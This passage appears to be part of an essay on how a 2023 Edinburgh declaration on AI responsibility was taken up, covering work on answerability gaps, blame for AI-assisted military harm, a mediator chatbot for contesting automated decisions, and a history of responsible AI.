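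Kiener's account implies that the remote evaluator and the rest of the team all owe the patient an answer. Vallor and Vierkant's account leaves it unclear whether any of them does, since the patient never placed trust in any of them. Kiener seems right here. The lorry driver was a stranger to the child's family and still owes them an answer, so a duty to answer needn't depend on an earlier relationship. But Vallor and Vierkant better explain why the patient may never hear from anyone. When a whole team shares a duty to someone none of them will meet, each member can easily leave it to the others.

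The company could perhaps answer as a group. Vallor and Vierkant discuss a proposal by the philosopher Astola that organisations should develop good character of their own, so that they do less harm in future. They doubt this would solve the problem, because it requires a shared identity, and an autonomous system usually depends on several organisations. Even in a virtuous company, an employee might have as little power as the airline agent and could offer only a sincere apology.

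Vallor and Vierkant admit that they have a precise diagnosis but only "incomplete indications of the shape of a solution". They expect the answer to resemble whatever would bring large institutions closer to the people they affect. They say any solution must preserve people's ability to confront one another about a harm and get a meaningful response. According to Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap*, they are supervising an Edinburgh doctoral project on the problem, which should run until August 2028.

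## How has the declaration been taken up?

Few people seem to have used the declaration. A web search for its exact title found only RAi UK's page and a notice for a public discussion in Edinburgh, and a search of preprints found only Devitt's chapter on military AI. These searches could easily have missed other uses, especially citations deep inside long documents. Researchers in Edinburgh have continued to write about the same ideas, but the overlap in authors doesn't show that the declaration influenced the later work.

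### A toolkit without examples

RAi UK lists the declaration among its toolkits, which is slightly odd because it sets out a view of responsibility and people usually expect a toolkit to help them do something. The promised expanded version, with concrete examples, would have fitted better. In July 2026, three years after the meeting, the page still said this version would follow "soon" and linked only to the original text. The researchers may have published it elsewhere, but more likely they never finished it, since their grants probably ran out in mid-2024.

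Examples would have made the declaration more useful. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (November 2025) reported that organisations broadly agree on principles such as fairness and accountability but struggle to apply them from day to day. In healthcare and law, it can be unclear what responsible design looks like in practice. The white paper drew partly on the TAS programme but still listed as an open question how to avoid accountability gaps when several parties and AI subsystems contribute to an outcome.

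### The discussion in Edinburgh

On 27 March 2024 the university's Edinburgh Futures Institute held a public event called "Who is Responsible for Responsible AI?". According to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Technomoral Conversations* (2024), it took inspiration from the declaration and asked what would make talk of responsible AI lead to real change. Vallor chaired it. The speakers were:

- Rachel Coldicutt, who runs the research consultancy Careful Industries and sat on the board of the communications regulator Ofcom until 2023
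- Rhianne Jones, from the BBC's research and development department
- Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who has studied the governance of driverless cars
- Steph Wright, head of the Scottish AI Alliance, which is putting Scotland's AI strategy into effect

The Edinburgh Futures Institute posted a recording but no transcript or summary, and its descriptions of the event give the topic but not the speakers' arguments, so it is unclear how much they discussed the declaration itself. Vallor's talk of almost the same name was online five days before the researchers met in July 2023, so the question in the title predates that meeting. Some of the speakers had ties to the programmes behind the event and the declaration. Jones advised the TAS hub, and Stilgoe helped to lead UKRI's responsible AI programme. The event shows that the declaration prompted discussion in these circles, but not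 that it persuaded anyone.

### Blame for civilian deaths

The one substantial use of the declaration is in Devitt's chapter on who is responsible when soldiers working with AI harm civilians. Militaries often blame a few "bad apples" who commit crimes, or "mad apples" who can no longer make sound decisions. Devitt adds a third possibility, that militaries "cook" good apples by putting soldiers in situations where they can't decide well.

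AI can do this by taking over the judgements on which a decision depends. Devitt describes a system that was supposed to recognise serious covid from medical scans. The sickest patients were often lying down when scanned, so the system learned to predict the illness from the patient's position. An officer who gets a similarly flawed assessment of a target during a battle has little chance of spotting the mistake. Devitt thinks that such an officer doesn't know enough to be responsible, even if the procedure requires a human to approve the strike. But after a disaster, the public is likely to want the officer punished, and the people who built and bought the system may escape attention.

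Devitt's conditions for blame include the traditional ones of knowledge and control. The person's action must also have caused or contributed significantly to the harm, and it must have been faulty through intent, recklessness or negligence. Someone who was misinformed isn't to blame unless they prevented themselves from being properly informed.

Devitt uses the declaration to argue that anyone assigning blame must also consider the duties and expectations of organisations and institutions. Suppose a military gives an operator ten seconds to accept or reject each target the software proposes. Before blaming the operator for a wrong choice, an investigator would need to ask why the military thought ten seconds was enough.

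The declaration supports this argument, but Devitt could probably have made it without the declaration. A first version of the chapter appeared in November 2022, eight months before the Edinburgh meeting. Devitt also relies on a 2013 book by Neta Crawford, who argued that militaries treat many civilian deaths as accidents when those deaths result from rules of engagement and standard procedures. Crawford wanted to hold military organisations, as well as individuals, morally responsible. Devitt takes this as a premise but acknowledges the objection that an organisation can't feel guilt or shame.

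That objection is more serious for the Edinburgh philosophers than for Devitt. Devitt mainly wants to stop militaries from blaming the wrong people, and showing that the procedures were at fault may be enough for that. Vallor and Vierkant want someone to face the people who were harmed and be open to their response. A family whose house was bombed has few ways to confront a foreign air force, and a ruling that the air force was at fault wouldn't by itself give them another.

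### Software that helps people get an answer

Vallor's own project continued to work on getting people an answer. *Responsible Agency Through Answerability* (Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, 2023), a five-page symposium paper, presented the approach. Hatherall and colleagues gave more detail about the research in a poster outlining their mediator program. They held 12 preliminary conversations and 13 interviews with people in health, finance and government, including clinicians, data scientists and policy advisers. They also planned workshops and ran four focus groups of eight people, one for each of these fields and one for the public.

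The early findings suggest that people want to know how a system works and why it reached its decision, but also who else relies on it. This is especially true in healthcare, where a patient may want to know whether their clinician uses the system often. When little is at stake, people will accept answers from the system itself if these are accurate and concise and allow follow-up questions. Organisations knew that they should provide answers, but they were guessing what people wanted, based on experience from before they had such systems.

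Hatherall and Sethi (2025) analysed four focus groups in *Exploring Expert and Public Perceptions of Answerability and Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. They found that answerability helped only in some settings, and that people often needed answers about what a system would do in future, which fits the declaration's idea of a continuing duty. The public and the professionals also disagreed about what counted as harm. This disagreement complicates any scheme in which an organisation decides when it owes someone an answer.

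*Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues, 2023) contains the team's most concrete example, the case of a real patient called Kathryn, who has endometriosis. While she was in hospital, a member of staff told her she would get no more opioids and didn't explain why. She later discovered that an automated system had given her a high risk score for addiction because it had counted her sick dogs' prescriptions as hers. Another company had made the system, and its data came from the state, pharmacies and other healthcare providers. Kathryn had no obvious person to complain to.

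For cases like this, the researchers built their mediator program as a chatbot that works in three stages:

1. *Explanation.* The chatbot gives the reasons for the decision, and the patient can correct any that rest on wrong information. If it doesn't know the answer, it asks someone in the organisation.
2. *Action update.* The patient can ask the organisation to change the decision. Staff check the disputed information and decide whether to do so.
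3. *Remedy.* The organisation can offer compensation, or promise to change the algorithm so that it doesn't harm others in the same way.

The patient can ask for a human at any stage. In the researchers' demonstration, Kathryn says the prescriptions are wrong and the chatbot connects her to a hospital representative. The hospital checks, restarts her treatment and offers a remedy, which she accepts.

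This would help with part of the vulnerability gap, because a patient who doesn't know whom to ask would have somewhere to start. But the demonstration assumes that some of the hardest problems have already been solved. The hospital has agreed to run the chatbot, and everyone knows that an automated system stopped the treatment, which nobody told the real Kathryn. The chatbot can pass a complaint to the right person but can't make that person take it seriously, and the hospital can still refuse to change its decision. The researchers accept that an organisation may find it too costly to change a decision, in which case the conversation moves on to a remedy.

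Kathryn's case is the sort of example the declaration's expanded version could have used, but the paper came out two months after the declaration and doesn't cite it.

### A history that leaves the declaration out

The declaration is also missing from *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025), a history of responsible AI from the 1950s onwards written for BRAID, a £15.9 million UK research programme that Vallor co-directs. Tollon and Vallor write that the label "responsible AI" emerged in 2017 as a reassuring name for the work of AI companies and consultancies. They suggest that companies preferred it to "ethical AI" because ethics raises open questions about justice and the good life, while responsibility can sound like a matter of following the right process and filling in a checklist.

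Some of the study's lessons are close to the declaration. Tollon and Vallor argue that the makers of AI should also be responsible to people who never use it, such as artists who fear that image generators will destroy their livelihoods. They also argue that responsible AI is never finished, much as the declaration describes duties that continue to evolve. But they put more weight on incentives than the declaration does. If a manager can win promotion only by rushing a product to market, the team's good intentions won't prevent harm. They also want the field to rely less on fixed frameworks and toolkits and do more monitoring of systems once people are using them.

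The study cites "Find the Gap", and its timeline for 2023 includes the new AI safety institutes in Britain and America, but it doesn't mention the declaration. Vallor clearly knew about the declaration, since she chaired the discussion it inspired. She may have thought that the later paper made the case better, or that a short joint statement was too minor for a history of the whole field.

Tollon's CV lists another joint work, a 2026 chapter called "Entangling Ourselves with AI: Affirmative Responsibility and the Cultivation of Responsible Agency". One of his related talks is about taking responsibility in the absence of fault, so "affirmative responsibility" probably means accepting responsibility that others couldn't fairly impose. That would be close to Kiener's suggestion that people should volunteer to answer for AI. The CV doesn't show whether the chapter cites the declaration, and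 the bibliographic record of the 2023 symposium paper doesn't show whether that paper does.

### Policy and industry

Neither search found a law, a regulator's guidance or a company policy that cites the declaration. This is weak evidence that none exists, because neither search targeted such documents. Officials also often borrow ideas without naming their source.

Hatherall and Sethi found a serious lack of clarity about what UK regulators expect of autonomous systems, which left room for the declaration to have influence. Tollon has written entries on "moral responsibility", "agency" and "responsible AI" for an online glossary for policymakers, produced with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Edinburgh's ideas could reach officials this way, but the glossary doesn't show that government acted on them. Tollon and Vallor describe a wide gap between scholarly work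 on responsibility and what policymakers and companies mean by the word.

The declaration also came at a poor time to influence industry. In 2023, Meta broke up its responsible AI team and Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team, though it kept its Office of Responsible AI. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI weapons.

Even a company that did cite the declaration might not have changed much. More than 80 sets of guidelines for responsible AI were already public by 2019. Tollon and Vallor cite a 2021 study which found that, of 24 large technology firms that had adopted guidelines, only half had taken any concrete steps to put them into practice.
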